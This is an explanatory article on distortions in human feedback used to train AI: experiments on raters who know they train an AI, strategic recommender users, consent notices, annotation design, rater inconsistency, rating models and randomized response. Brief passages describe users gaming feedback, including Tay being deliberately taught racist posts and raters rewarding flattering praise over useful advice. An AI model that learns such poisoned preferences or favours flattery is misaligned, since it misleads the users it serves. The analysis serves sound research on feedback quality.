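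*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments. In one version, the researchers removed the icon and participants still gave up money to make the AI fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*. The icon was therefore not the whole explanation, though participants could still have guessed that the researchers were interested in how people train AI.

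An AI's involvement can itself change people's choices. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), people were more likely to give up a guaranteed reward if an AI, rather than a random system, had predicted their choice. This effect is unlikely to explain the ultimatum-game results, because the uninformed participants also received half of their offers from an AI, and neither group showed a detectable difference in how they responded to offers from an AI and from a person.

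Participants in the 2024 study played again two or three days later, after the researchers had told them that they were no longer training an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. Treiman and colleagues call this a habit, although the first session took only about five minutes. Participants may instead have wanted to be consistent, or they may have decided in the first session what a fair offer was and seen no reason to change their minds.

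### Quick reactions or careful teaching

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the AI's role. In the earlier experiments, the AI would learn to propose splits, so participants who expected to face it could gain from rejecting low offers. In this study, it would learn to respond to proposals that participants or other people would make in a later session. Participants who expected to make those proposals would want the AI to accept almost any offer. They could earn the most in both sessions by accepting low offers themselves.

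Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train AI. The rejections are good evidence that participants weren't acting out of self-interest, but weaker evidence that they were relying on intuition, because someone could think carefully and still decide that an AI should refuse unfair offers.

The researchers did not ask participants in the 2024 experiments why they chose as they did, and Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that they "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The mention of training may simply have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

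### Users who steer their recommendations

Users of music and video services also train algorithms, usually for their own benefit. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish a naive user, who responds to each item only according to how much she enjoys it, from a strategic user, who also considers what the service will show her next:

$$\text{naive: } \max_{B_t} U(Z_t, B_t) \qquad\qquad \text{strategic: } \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right]$$

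Here Z_t is the item at step t, B_t is her response, such as a like or a skip, and U is her enjoyment. The strategic user chooses the response rule π that maximises her expected enjoyment over all T steps, given how she thinks the algorithm works. With only one step, the two users behave identically. A naive user's behaviour should therefore not depend on what she believes about the algorithm, or on whether any recommendations will follow.

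Cen and colleagues varied both beliefs in an experiment with a music player they built, and analysed data from 657 people. They told a random half of participants that the algorithm would recommend music to them at the end, and the others that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second of two five-minute sessions, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The player actually chose songs at random throughout, so differences in the music could not explain differences in behaviour.

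Participants told that likes and dislikes mattered rated an average of 11.7 songs, while those told that listening time mattered rated 6.4. Promising people recommendations led them to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip more songs within the first five seconds.

Demand characteristics could explain why people click "like" more after hearing that likes matter. Cen and colleagues reply that the promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls the instructions never mentioned, such as pause. But one of their results fits the strategic account poorly. If people were steering their recommendations, the information about the algorithm should have changed behavior most among those who expected to receive recommendations. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, so even people with nothing to gain adapted to the algorithm. They may have been following habits from other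 music services, or helping the researchers learn their tastes.

In a survey after the experiment, about 47% of participants described behaving strategically on services they use in everyday life. This figure is rough because Cen and colleagues had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely between them. One participant gave a thumbs up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk, and explained, "Sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed so that the service would not flood them with similar ones.

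### How the same strategy could work on a chatbot

A user who finds a chatbot too wordy could try to make it briefer by always choosing the shorter of two answers, even when the longer one is more useful. She would be objecting to the chatbot's wordiness in general, but the reward model would be trained as if she had judged the shorter answer better in each pair.

People can also influence the result by exaggerating their answers on a rating scale. Suppose a developer asks 11 people how warm a chatbot should be, from 0 to 10, and uses the average. Ten of the answers average 5, and the eleventh person wants a 6. If she answers honestly, the result is 5.1. If she answers 10, it is 5.5, which is closer to what she wants. The developer could remove this incentive by using the median instead, since exaggerating a score that is already above the median doesn't change the median.

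Music listeners mostly influence their own recommendations, whereas feedback on a chatbot can change its answers for everyone. A single chatbot user has less influence than a single listener, but users with a shared aim can have a lot. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and antisemitic posts, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

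### Which behaviour shows the true preference?

All this assumes that people's behaviour when they don't know about the training is the standard, and that any departure from it is a distortion. Treiman and colleagues make the same disputable assumption when they call the changed behaviour a bias.

The best argument for training an AI on people's ordinary behavior is that it often has to deal with people as they are. Treiman gives the example of a self-driving car. People who knew they were training it might drive with unusual care. A car that learned to expect perfect driving could then be more dangerous in St. Louis, where drivers often run short yellow lights.

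People who deliberately teach an AI also have to guess how it learns. In their 2023 study, Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would use their choices. Rejecting a $2 offer might teach an AI that proposes splits to offer more, but an AI that copies the participant would learn to reject $2. If raters guess wrong, their feedback reflects neither what they like nor what they want the AI to do. Even if they guess right, they are making rules for other users without having been chosen to do so.

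The opposing argument is that people who don't know they are training an AI are answering a different question. Someone who accepts $2 out of $10 shows that she prefers $2 to nothing, not that she thinks a machine should offer people $2. She might well object if she knew that her choice would help to set such a rule. On this view, telling her about the training corrects a mistaken belief that only her own payment is at stake, so her informed choice is a more considered judgement.

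It would be wrong to call people's choices "considered" if hearing about training only makes them react faster or more angrily. The 2025 paper and Kool's remarks both count somewhat against that possibility. The persistence of the behaviour could support either interpretation, because people keep to habits as well as to standards they have thought about. A better test would be to explain to participants exactly how the AI learns, show them their choices from both settings, and ask which ones they want it to learn from.

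Which standard to use should depend on what the feedback is for. To predict which answer a user will find helpful, or how people will respond to an offer, a developer needs behaviour as close as possible to ordinary use. Informed judgements are more appropriate for rules that affect other people, such as when a chatbot should refuse a request or how frank it should be with someone in distress. The raters should then know how the training works and represent the people the rule will affect.

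RLHF often uses a single reward score both to predict whether users will be satisfied and to determine how a chatbot ought to behave. An applicant may enjoy praise for her own cover letter and still think that a chatbot used by millions should be blunt about weak ones. Her choice in ordinary use helps predict whether she will be satisfied, while the choice she makes knowing that it trains the chatbot is better evidence of how the chatbot ought to treat applicants. A developer who pools the two kinds of choices can't tell whether the score reflects users' satisfaction or their views on how the chatbot should behave.

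### Consent notices divide the raters

Developers may unintentionally pool feedback from people who know how their data will train an AI with feedback from people who don't, because many people agree to AI training without reading what it involves. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some ultimatum-game players choose whether to take part in AI training and whether to read how their data would train an AI for future participants. Most opted in, and most did not read the information. Those who opted in without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, people spent a similar amount of time reading brief and detailed notices, and both kinds changed behaviour similarly.

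In the 2023 experiments, everyone in the training groups saw a reminder in every round, which was much harder to ignore than an optional notice. This may be why those groups changed their behaviour on average and people who merely opted in did not. But the readers in the 2026 experiment chose to read the information, so they may already have cared more about fairness. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference between readers and non-readers the information caused.

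When only some raters read the notice that they are training an AI, a change to the notice can look like a change in raters' preferences. For example, 60% of raters who read it might choose the franker of two outputs, compared with 50% of those who don't.

| Share of raters who read the notice | Share choosing the franker output | Implied reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 52.5% | 0.10 |
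| 50% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 |

If a redesigned notice raised the share of raters who read it from 25% to 50%, the reward gap would double, even though the outputs and the raters' views of them had not changed.

Disclosure can also affect who takes part. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 610 people and found that unclear risks of a data leak made them less likely to use personalised AI. The threat of a leak did not affect how participants later bargained with algorithms.

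People may also opt in because they want influence. TechRadar's *Thousands of YouTubers are letting AI firms train models* reports that many video creators let AI companies use their work without direct payment, and suggests that some hope to shape how AI presents information. Others may withdraw. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (2024), a study of contributors to the photo platform Unsplash, notes that creators can limit access to existing work or stop making new work. If raters behave similarly, those who consent will overrepresent people who want to teach the AI something.

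### Recording what raters knew

With every label, a developer can store information about the rater's awareness that she is training an AI, including which notice she saw, whether she opened the details, how long she spent on them and whether she had trained an AI before. The developer can also ask what she thinks will happen to her answers, but should wait until she has finished rating, because the question could make her think about training and rate differently.

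These records show whether readers and non-readers differ, but not why. To find out, the developer can show everyone the notice and give a random half a prominent prompt to read it. Suppose the prompt raises the share of readers from 20% to 60%, and the share choosing the franker output rises from 52% to 56%. The effect of reading is then:

$$\frac{56 - 52}{0.60 - 0.20} = 10 \ \text{percentage points}$$

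This estimate applies to raters who read the notice only because of the prompt, and it assumes that the prompt affects their choices only by getting them to read it. With one label per rater, the developer would need about 2,450 raters in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point difference.

The developer can then include raters' awareness in the reward model, so that it predicts one score from informed raters and another from uninformed raters for the same output. The developer would train the chatbot on the informed score for a rule about refusals, and use the uninformed score to predict satisfaction. The two scores will still reflect any differences between people who read notices and people who don't, unless the developer uses the random prompt to separate those differences from the effect of awareness.

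Raters can't refuse to train an AI if they don't know they are doing it, though not telling them may seem simpler. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* explains that informed consent in research means participants have a sense of a project's goals and limits, know how researchers store their information and understand that they can stop providing it. A rater who judges jokes about immigrants or answers about abortion may have good reasons not to want a company to build a product from her opinions.

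Concealment might not produce natural behaviour. In the experiment by Cen and colleagues, participants who were told nothing about how the algorithm learned used likes and dislikes more than those who were told that listening time mattered. The uninformed participants seem to have assumed from experience that likes would count. Many chatbot users probably make similar assumptions about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If users discovered that a company had misled them, they would also have less reason to answer its next question honestly.

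A developer can get a comparison group without deceiving anyone. It can promise a random set of raters that it will use their ratings only to check the other raters' feedback, never to train a model, and then keep that promise. These raters should have no experience training an AI, because participants in the 2024 experiments continued to behave differently even after the researchers told them that the training was over.

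## How to find out whether a feedback dataset is distorted

A feedback dataset usually records which output each rater chose and little about how the developer asked. To find out whether the way of asking influenced the choices, the developer has to collect some labels by asking similar raters in different ways or by asking the same rater again.

### Split-ballot experiments

In a split-ballot experiment, survey researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a question and compare the answers. In a well-known example, one version asks whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertisements on television and the other asks whether it should "allow" them. The two questions are logically equivalent, but the wording changes the results. Because assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance must come from the wording, and researchers can detect it without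 knowing what anyone really thinks.

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) applied the method to labelling in *Annotation Sensitivity*, which compared five designs of one task. They recruited 917 annotators in the United States and randomly assigned each to one design. Every group read the same definitions and examples and labelled the same 3,000 tweets, with three annotators per tweet in each group.

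| Design | How the screens asked | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

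In designs D and E, annotators applied each label less often when it came in the second round. Kern and colleagues suspect fatigue, since the annotators were then reading the same tweets, up to 50 of them, for the second time. Design A produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues think it is the most common design because it takes the fewest clicks. Its annotators may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them dwell on the difference between the two. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because a split ballot identifies a cause only when the versions differ in a single respect. The researchers regret not adding a version of A with the buttons in reverse order.

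Kern and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each group's labels, using BERT, a small language model that researchers often adapt for sorting text. They tested all five on labels pooled from every design. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label, ranged from 77.2% to 80.2% for offensive language and from 68.1% to 70.4% for hate speech. These differences in accuracy were modest, but the classifiers disagreed noticeably about individual tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement on offensive language ranged from 0.68 (A and B) to 0.90 (C and D).

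None of this shows which design is best, as Kern and colleagues acknowledge. Without an independent standard for hate speech, we can't tell whether a rate of 27% or 34% is more accurate.

Researchers have done less of this with the comparisons that RLHF uses. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports a randomised experiment that changed only the question people answered when comparing two examples of an agent's behaviour. One version steered them towards the reward the agent collected, another towards the quality of its decisions, and a third was neutral. The wording had a reliable effect in only some settings. A developer therefore can't rely on an estimate from the tweets and has to test the question it uses.

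### What the rater saw just before

The previous item can also affect how a rater labels the current one. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn) found evidence of this in three crowdsourced datasets. After a poor item, the next score may rise because the new item looks good by comparison, or fall because the rater is still in a critical mood.

*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that Beck and colleagues (2024) found order effects in the labelling of hate speech and offensive language. Annotators for the Estonian dataset scored how subjective texts were, and one noticed that they tended to score a text lower than usual after several highly subjective ones in a row.

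The order of the questions can also affect the answers. Kern and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Beck and others in which annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech first, and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

When each rater sees the items in a different random order, the previous item still influences the next label, but the effect largely averages out because each output follows different items for different raters. If everyone sees the same order, an output that follows a weak one has its labels shifted in the same direction by every rater, and adding raters won't remove the shift.

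### Asking the same rater twice

A developer can check whether an individual rater's answer is stable by showing her the same item again after she has had time to forget it. Split ballots can't show this because they compare groups. *Consistency is Key* (2023) repeated items in four language-labelling tasks and found that annotators often contradicted themselves.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this kind on chatbot answers. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better", but with so few pairs that difference could be chance. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgements.

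Agreement of 68% sounds worse than it is. Leave ties aside, and suppose a rater picks her favoured output with probability p each time, independently. She gives the same answer twice with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. A group of raters who each pick their favourite four times out of five would produce exactly this result, and averaging over many of them would recover the preference. Agreement near 50% would be more worrying, since coin-flipping produces it.

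Repeat ratings can also make annotators look more consistent than they are. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators scored pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then scored some pairs again after a long delay and in reversed order. Every repeat score was within one point of the original, but that tolerance is generous, since scores chosen at random would meet it 52% of the time. Annotators who are consistent with themselves can also differ from each other, and in this study they agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.47 for the overall score).

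### Answers with no opinion behind them

In the 1960s, the political scientist Philip Converse found that when an interviewer repeated a political question months later, many people gave answers almost unrelated to their first ones. He concluded that these people had no opinion, and he called their answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that RLHF data also contains non-attitudes, and sort raters' responses into four types.

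| Type | What lies behind the answer | What they advise | Cases among 44 inconsistent repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask more carefully | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | Repair the task or screen raters | 4 |
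| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | Train on it | 1 |

The 44 cases come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses. In each case, one person gave different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude because they can't think of a preference that would explain it. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers class this as a constructed preference because a reader could see the answer as balanced or as evasive. The artefacts were cases like a chatbot repeating the user's message word for word, which one person scored at 47 and at 1.

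The 57% in the table applies only to repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected no others. As they point out, this selection rules out any estimate of how common non-attitudes are in RLHF feedback. The classification also depends on their judgement of whether a stable preference is plausible, and they considered the type of content when making that judgement. Their finding that every inconsistency about a greeting was a non-attitude is therefore partly a result of how they defined the types.

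The way PRISM collected its scores raises further doubts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants moved a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and never saw the number. Even someone with a firm opinion would have struggled to repeat a score exactly. After the first turn of a conversation, participants rated two responses from the same model together. If the model produced the same text twice, some of the 44 "repeats" may come from a single screen. Different scores there would still be odd, but they wouldn't show that an opinion had changed over time.

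Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency more broadly, by comparing the scores that one person gave to similar prompts. In PRISM, 136 of 683 such pairs (20%) differed by at least 15 points. In an appendix, they report 43,933 pairs at the same level of similarity, of which 55% differed. The rate of inconsistency depends on which pairs count as similar.

### The same request in other words

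The framing test used PluriHarms, a dataset Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built by asking 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words, so a rater who responds to the meaning should score both prompts about equally. In 16.7% of 281 cases, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

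The averages for the three pairs are more informative than the extreme cases:

| Pair | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's controls | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, more than a fifth of raters changed their scores a lot, but in both directions, so the average barely moved. A developer with enough raters could tolerate this. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and adding raters would not correct that. But the two reactor prompts may not be fully equivalent. One mentions ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, and the other mentions maximising power output, so a rater could reasonably find the first more worrying.

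The test also lacks a baseline, because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice. Some of the large differences might have appeared even if the wording had not changed. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own survey, but it had only 15 participants and two pairs of prompts, one of which showed a significant shift.

### Do 18.6% of harm labels flip?

The paper's most striking claim is that removing the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Here "inconsistent" means something different from changing one's mind about an identical item. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

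$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of her scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of equally many of her scores drawn at random}}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a prompt's theme does little to predict how a rater will score it. Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts 13 points more harmful than the others did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent raters tend to be more permissive, and that their inconsistency is not just random noise.

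However, the ratio may penalise good raters. Li and colleagues generated prompts at different levels of harm, from benign to clearly dangerous, so a theme like self-harm can include both a question about keeping someone safe and a request for dangerous instructions. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 has a high variance within the theme because she noticed the difference in harm.

The 18.6% figure is hard to reproduce from the paper's appendix. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28 flips, or 18.7%, so the published figure seems to add the flips from both exercises, and 11% is the better estimate of how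 often filtering for consistency changes a verdict. Some verdicts on borderline prompts would also flip if a developer dropped a random half of the raters.

Even the lower figure would matter to a developer who uses five raters per prompt. But it can't show which verdicts are right, because these data include no outside standard for harm. The stricter raters may be more careful, or they may react to alarming topics without reading closely. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

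### Can a statistical model absorb the errors?

Many statisticians would object that we don't need to sort answers into types, because a good model of the raters can correct for their errors. Such models are old and widely used. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) builds on one by Dawid and Skene that estimates how often each rater recognises true cases and how often she rejects false ones. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) separates the quality of an AI output from the rater's severity and her tendency to stay near the middle of the scale.

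A simple version covers raters who decide whether an output is acceptable:

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = a_j\,(q_i - s_j)$$

Here q_i is the quality of output i, s_j is the severity of rater j, and a_j is her consistency. If an output has a quality of 1 and raters have a consistency of 1, a lenient rater with a severity of −1 accepts it 88% of the time, while a strict rater with a severity of 1 accepts it 50% of the time. If the lenient rater's consistency were only 0.5, she would accept it 73% of the time. At a consistency of zero, she would accept any output 50% of the time, so her ratings would give the model no information.

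For scales with more than two points, researchers often use the many-facet Rasch model, which adds a threshold for each step up the scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits it to human ratings of summaries and adds a term for how hard it is to score well on each criterion. The standard model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, but *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) discusses newer versions that don't. A rater's severity can also drift during a project, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns, so a single estimate may not be enough.

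To estimate these terms, the developer needs raters whose work overlaps. If Ana and Ruth judge some of the same outputs and Ana accepts fewer of them, the developer can attribute the difference to her severity. Without any overlap, direct or through other raters, Ana's lower acceptance rate could be due to her having received worse outputs.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such models but argue that the four types of response need different treatment. There is no preference to recover from a non-attitude, while a constructed preference does carry information, though it depends on the wording. They add that standard noise models handle errors poorly when the errors tend in one direction, as they believe those in the permissive ratings do.

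The reply is only partly convincing. A model can give each item its own terms, as Han and colleagues do, so it could learn to give little weight to scores for greetings. A severity term can also adjust for individual raters who lean permissive. But if every rater answered the same question, the data contain no variation in wording, so a model cannot adjust for its effect.

These models also can't identify the absolute levels of quality and severity, even with unlimited data. Adding 2 to every output's quality and 2 to every rater's severity leaves q_i − s_j unchanged, so the model fits equally well. Analysts usually set the average severity to zero, which amounts to assuming that the raters are right on average. This assumption does no harm when choosing between outputs.

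If all raters share a bias towards one feature, the model's estimates will be wrong, and the error can't be detected from the labels. For example, if they all judge outputs that open with praise as if their quality were 0.5 higher, the estimates for those outputs will be 0.5 too high. The labels would look the same if praise really made those answers better.

### A bias that passes every check

Suppose a developer shows raters 20 pairs of AI-written comments on cover letters. In each pair, comment A gives slightly more useful advice and comment B opens with praise. All the raters believe the developer wants a friendly assistant, and they all choose B every time.

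When the raters see the pairs again a week later, they choose B again, so agreement over time is 100%, as is agreement between raters. Their choices don't change if the outputs are swapped on the screen, or if they are asked which response is "more helpful" rather than which "assists the user more effectively". A statistical model estimates that all the raters share the same leaning and are perfectly consistent. The dataset does very well on all of these measures even though every label in it is wrong.

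Another rater might be unsure what the company wants and so pick A about half the time. Only her answers would contain any information about the quality of the advice, but she would also be the only rater to fail the checks, so a developer who filters out inconsistent raters would remove her.

*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) makes the same point in general terms: ratings can be highly reliable because several raters agree on a biased assessment. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), for example, annotators compared pairs of chatbot responses containing advertisements. The researchers collected judgements of the same pairs with and without a label marking the advertising, then split each set at random and checked whether both halves gave the same preferences. Reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it. A developer with only one of these datasets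 would see an excellent score but learn nothing about the label's effect, because the advertising was labelled either in both halves or in neither.

One way to expose a bias of this kind is to vary the suspected cause. If raters who don't know which company is asking choose B only 60% of the time, the company's name accounts for the other 40 points. The comparison can't show that 60% is the right figure, since both groups may share some other bias, and it can detect only causes the developer thought to vary.

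The developer can also check the feedback against an outside criterion, as Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau did when they compared graduates' answers with university records. It can run code and look up the answers to factual questions. For the cover letters, it could have applicants revise their drafts with one set of comments or the other, then ask recruiters who know nothing about the comments to judge the results. Many preferences, such as which joke is funnier, have no such criterion.

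### A minimal design for one project

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its name makes raters favour praise. It prepares 100 pairs of outputs, each with one output that opens with praise and one that doesn't. Each rater judges 20 of the pairs.

A random half of the raters see the company's name at the top of the screen, and the other half see only that an AI developer will use their answers. Both statements are true. Within each half, the developer randomly assigns one of two wordings, such as "Which response is more helpful?" and "Which response assists the user more effectively?" Ghafouri and colleagues recommend paired wordings like these and warn against adding a criterion, since "accurate and complete" asks for more than "accurate". Every rater gets the pairs of responses in a different random order, and software decides which response appears on the left.

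Some days later, each rater judges five of her pairs again. In a random half of these repeats, the two outputs swap positions. If raters match their earlier choices less often on the swapped pairs, position on the screen is affecting choices. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeats before judging an individual rater, so five are too few to exclude anyone. But across several hundred raters, five repeats each are enough to measure the stability of the dataset to within about two percentage points.

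The software also records how long each judgement takes, whether the rater changes her answer and how far into the session she is. If she chooses three seconds after two long outputs appear, she hasn't read them. Slower answers late in the session may mean that she is tired or that the pairs are harder. But timing won't reveal bias in answers she has thought about. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), annotators whose task drew on their lived experience gave higher harm ratings than a control group (3.12 against 2.78), but there was no detectable difference in the time they spent on each item.

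The developer should compare the full groups before removing fast raters. If the company's name makes raters work more carefully, removing the fast ones would take more raters from one group than the other, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

The number of raters depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Suppose that is a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who choose praise. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent labels in each group is

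$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.4975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}560$$

Labels from one rater resemble each other, so the developer must multiply this number of labels by the design effect. With 20 labels per rater and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, which gives about 4,520 labels, or 227 raters, per group. Rounding up to 228 lets the developer split each group evenly between the two wordings, so the two groups need 456 raters in total.

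The same 456 raters can be used to test the effect of wording with the same precision, because each wording appears equally often with and without the company's name. Testing whether the name matters more under one wording than the other would take about four times as many raters for an effect of the same size.

With the repeats, the project collects 11,400 labels, which cost $5,700 at 50 cents each, the price Ghafouri and colleagues use in their example. If both groups choose praise equally often, the 95% interval for the effect of the name still runs from −3.5 to 3.5 percentage points. A shift of 3.5 points from an even split would create a reward gap of 0.14, so a developer who needs to rule out a gap that large will have to recruit more raters.

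## Randomized response: hiding the single answer to free the rater

A split ballot can show that raters answer differently when their team leader will see their labels, but it can't make them more candid. Ana, the rater who calls a joke about immigrants harmful in case her team leader is reading, may not believe a promise of anonymity from the company that stores her labels. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) proposed a method that doesn't depend on such a promise. It adds chance to the answers so that even the interviewer can't tell what each person thinks, but the researcher can still estimate what proportion of the group holds a given view.

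### Warner's spinner

Suppose a developer wants to know what share of raters privately prefer the joke to a refusal. Each rater gets a spinner that lands on "I prefer the joke" with probability p and otherwise on "I prefer the refusal." She spins it where nobody can see the result, then says only whether the statement is true of her. A "yes" could come from a rater with either preference.

Let π be the share who prefer the joke, and assume that everyone follows the rules. Raters who prefer the joke say "yes" with probability p, and the others say "yes" with probability 1 − p. The overall share of "yes" answers is therefore

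$$\lambda = p\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)$$

The developer chose p and can count the "yes" answers, so it can solve for π:

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{\lambda} - (1-p)}{2p-1}$$

If p is 0.75 and 30% of raters prefer the joke, the share of "yes" answers is 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.40. Working backwards, the developer gets (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30.

A single answer still reveals a little about the rater. Of every 40 raters who say "yes", 22.5 on average prefer the joke and 17.5 don't, so a team leader who hears Ana say "yes" should raise his estimate that she likes the joke from 30% to 56%. A p closer to 0.5 would protect her better, but at exactly 0.5 the answers would reveal nothing about either Ana or the group.

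### What the noise costs

The variance of the estimate has two parts:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\pi}) = \frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{n} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n(2p-1)^2}$$

The first is the ordinary sampling error of a direct question to n people, and the second comes from the spinner. In the example they are 0.21/n and 0.75/n, which add up to 0.96/n. The developer therefore needs about 4.6 times as many raters as it would for an equally precise direct question. With 1,000 raters, the standard error is 3.1 percentage points instead of 1.4.

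This can still be a good bargain, because a larger sample reduces noise but not bias. Suppose some raters hide their preference when asked directly, so that the direct question yields 25% instead of 30%, and suppose the spinner makes everyone honest. The mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias, is then the same for both methods when

$$0.0025 + \frac{0.1875}{n} = \frac{0.96}{n}, \quad \text{so} \quad n \approx 309$$

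The spinner gives a better estimate than asking directly only when the developer collects more than roughly 300 answers. If the spinner removes only half of the bias, the threshold rises to about 400.

The accuracy of randomized response depends heavily on p. In one of Warner's examples, 40% of people belong to a minority and a tenth of that minority deny it, which biases a direct question by four percentage points. With 1,000 respondents, the mean squared error of randomized response is about a fifth of the direct question's when p is 0.9, but 3.4 times the direct question's when p is 0.6. The developer would prefer a high p, but people may need a low one to feel safe. Warner thought experiments were needed to find out how far people would cooperate.

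### Does it make people more honest?

*Meta-Analysis of Randomized Response Research* (Lensvelt-Mulders, Hox and colleagues, 2004) pooled 35 years of randomized response experiments. The best evidence comes from six studies in which the researchers already knew that every participant had the trait they were asking about, so any denial was false.

| Method | Groups of participants | Average share of false denials |
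|---|---|---|
| Randomized response | 7 | 38% |
| Face-to-face interview | 5 | 42% |
| Telephone interview | 1 | 46% |
| Paper questionnaire | 1 | 47% |
| Questions on a computer | 1 | 62% |

The paper's summary compares 38% for randomized response with 49% for the other methods. The 49% matches a simple average of the other four rows, three of which rest on a single group. Randomized response did only four points better than face-to-face interviews, the only alternative that several studies tested. Results varied widely between studies. In one on benefit fraud, 51% to 54% gave false denials with randomized response, compared with 75% face to face. In two others, randomized response produced more false denials than interviews did (43% against 40%, and 28% against 16%).

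Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues also analysed 32 studies that compared methods without knowing respondents' true answers. Randomized response did better on 168 of 226 questions, and its advantage tended to grow with the sensitivity of the topic. But doing better usually meant that more people appeared to have the embarrassing trait, and people who misunderstand the instructions can also raise that number.

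To see why, suppose a share s of respondents ignore Warner's spinner and answer at random. Half of them say "yes", and the estimate becomes

$$(1-s)\,\pi + \frac{s}{2}$$

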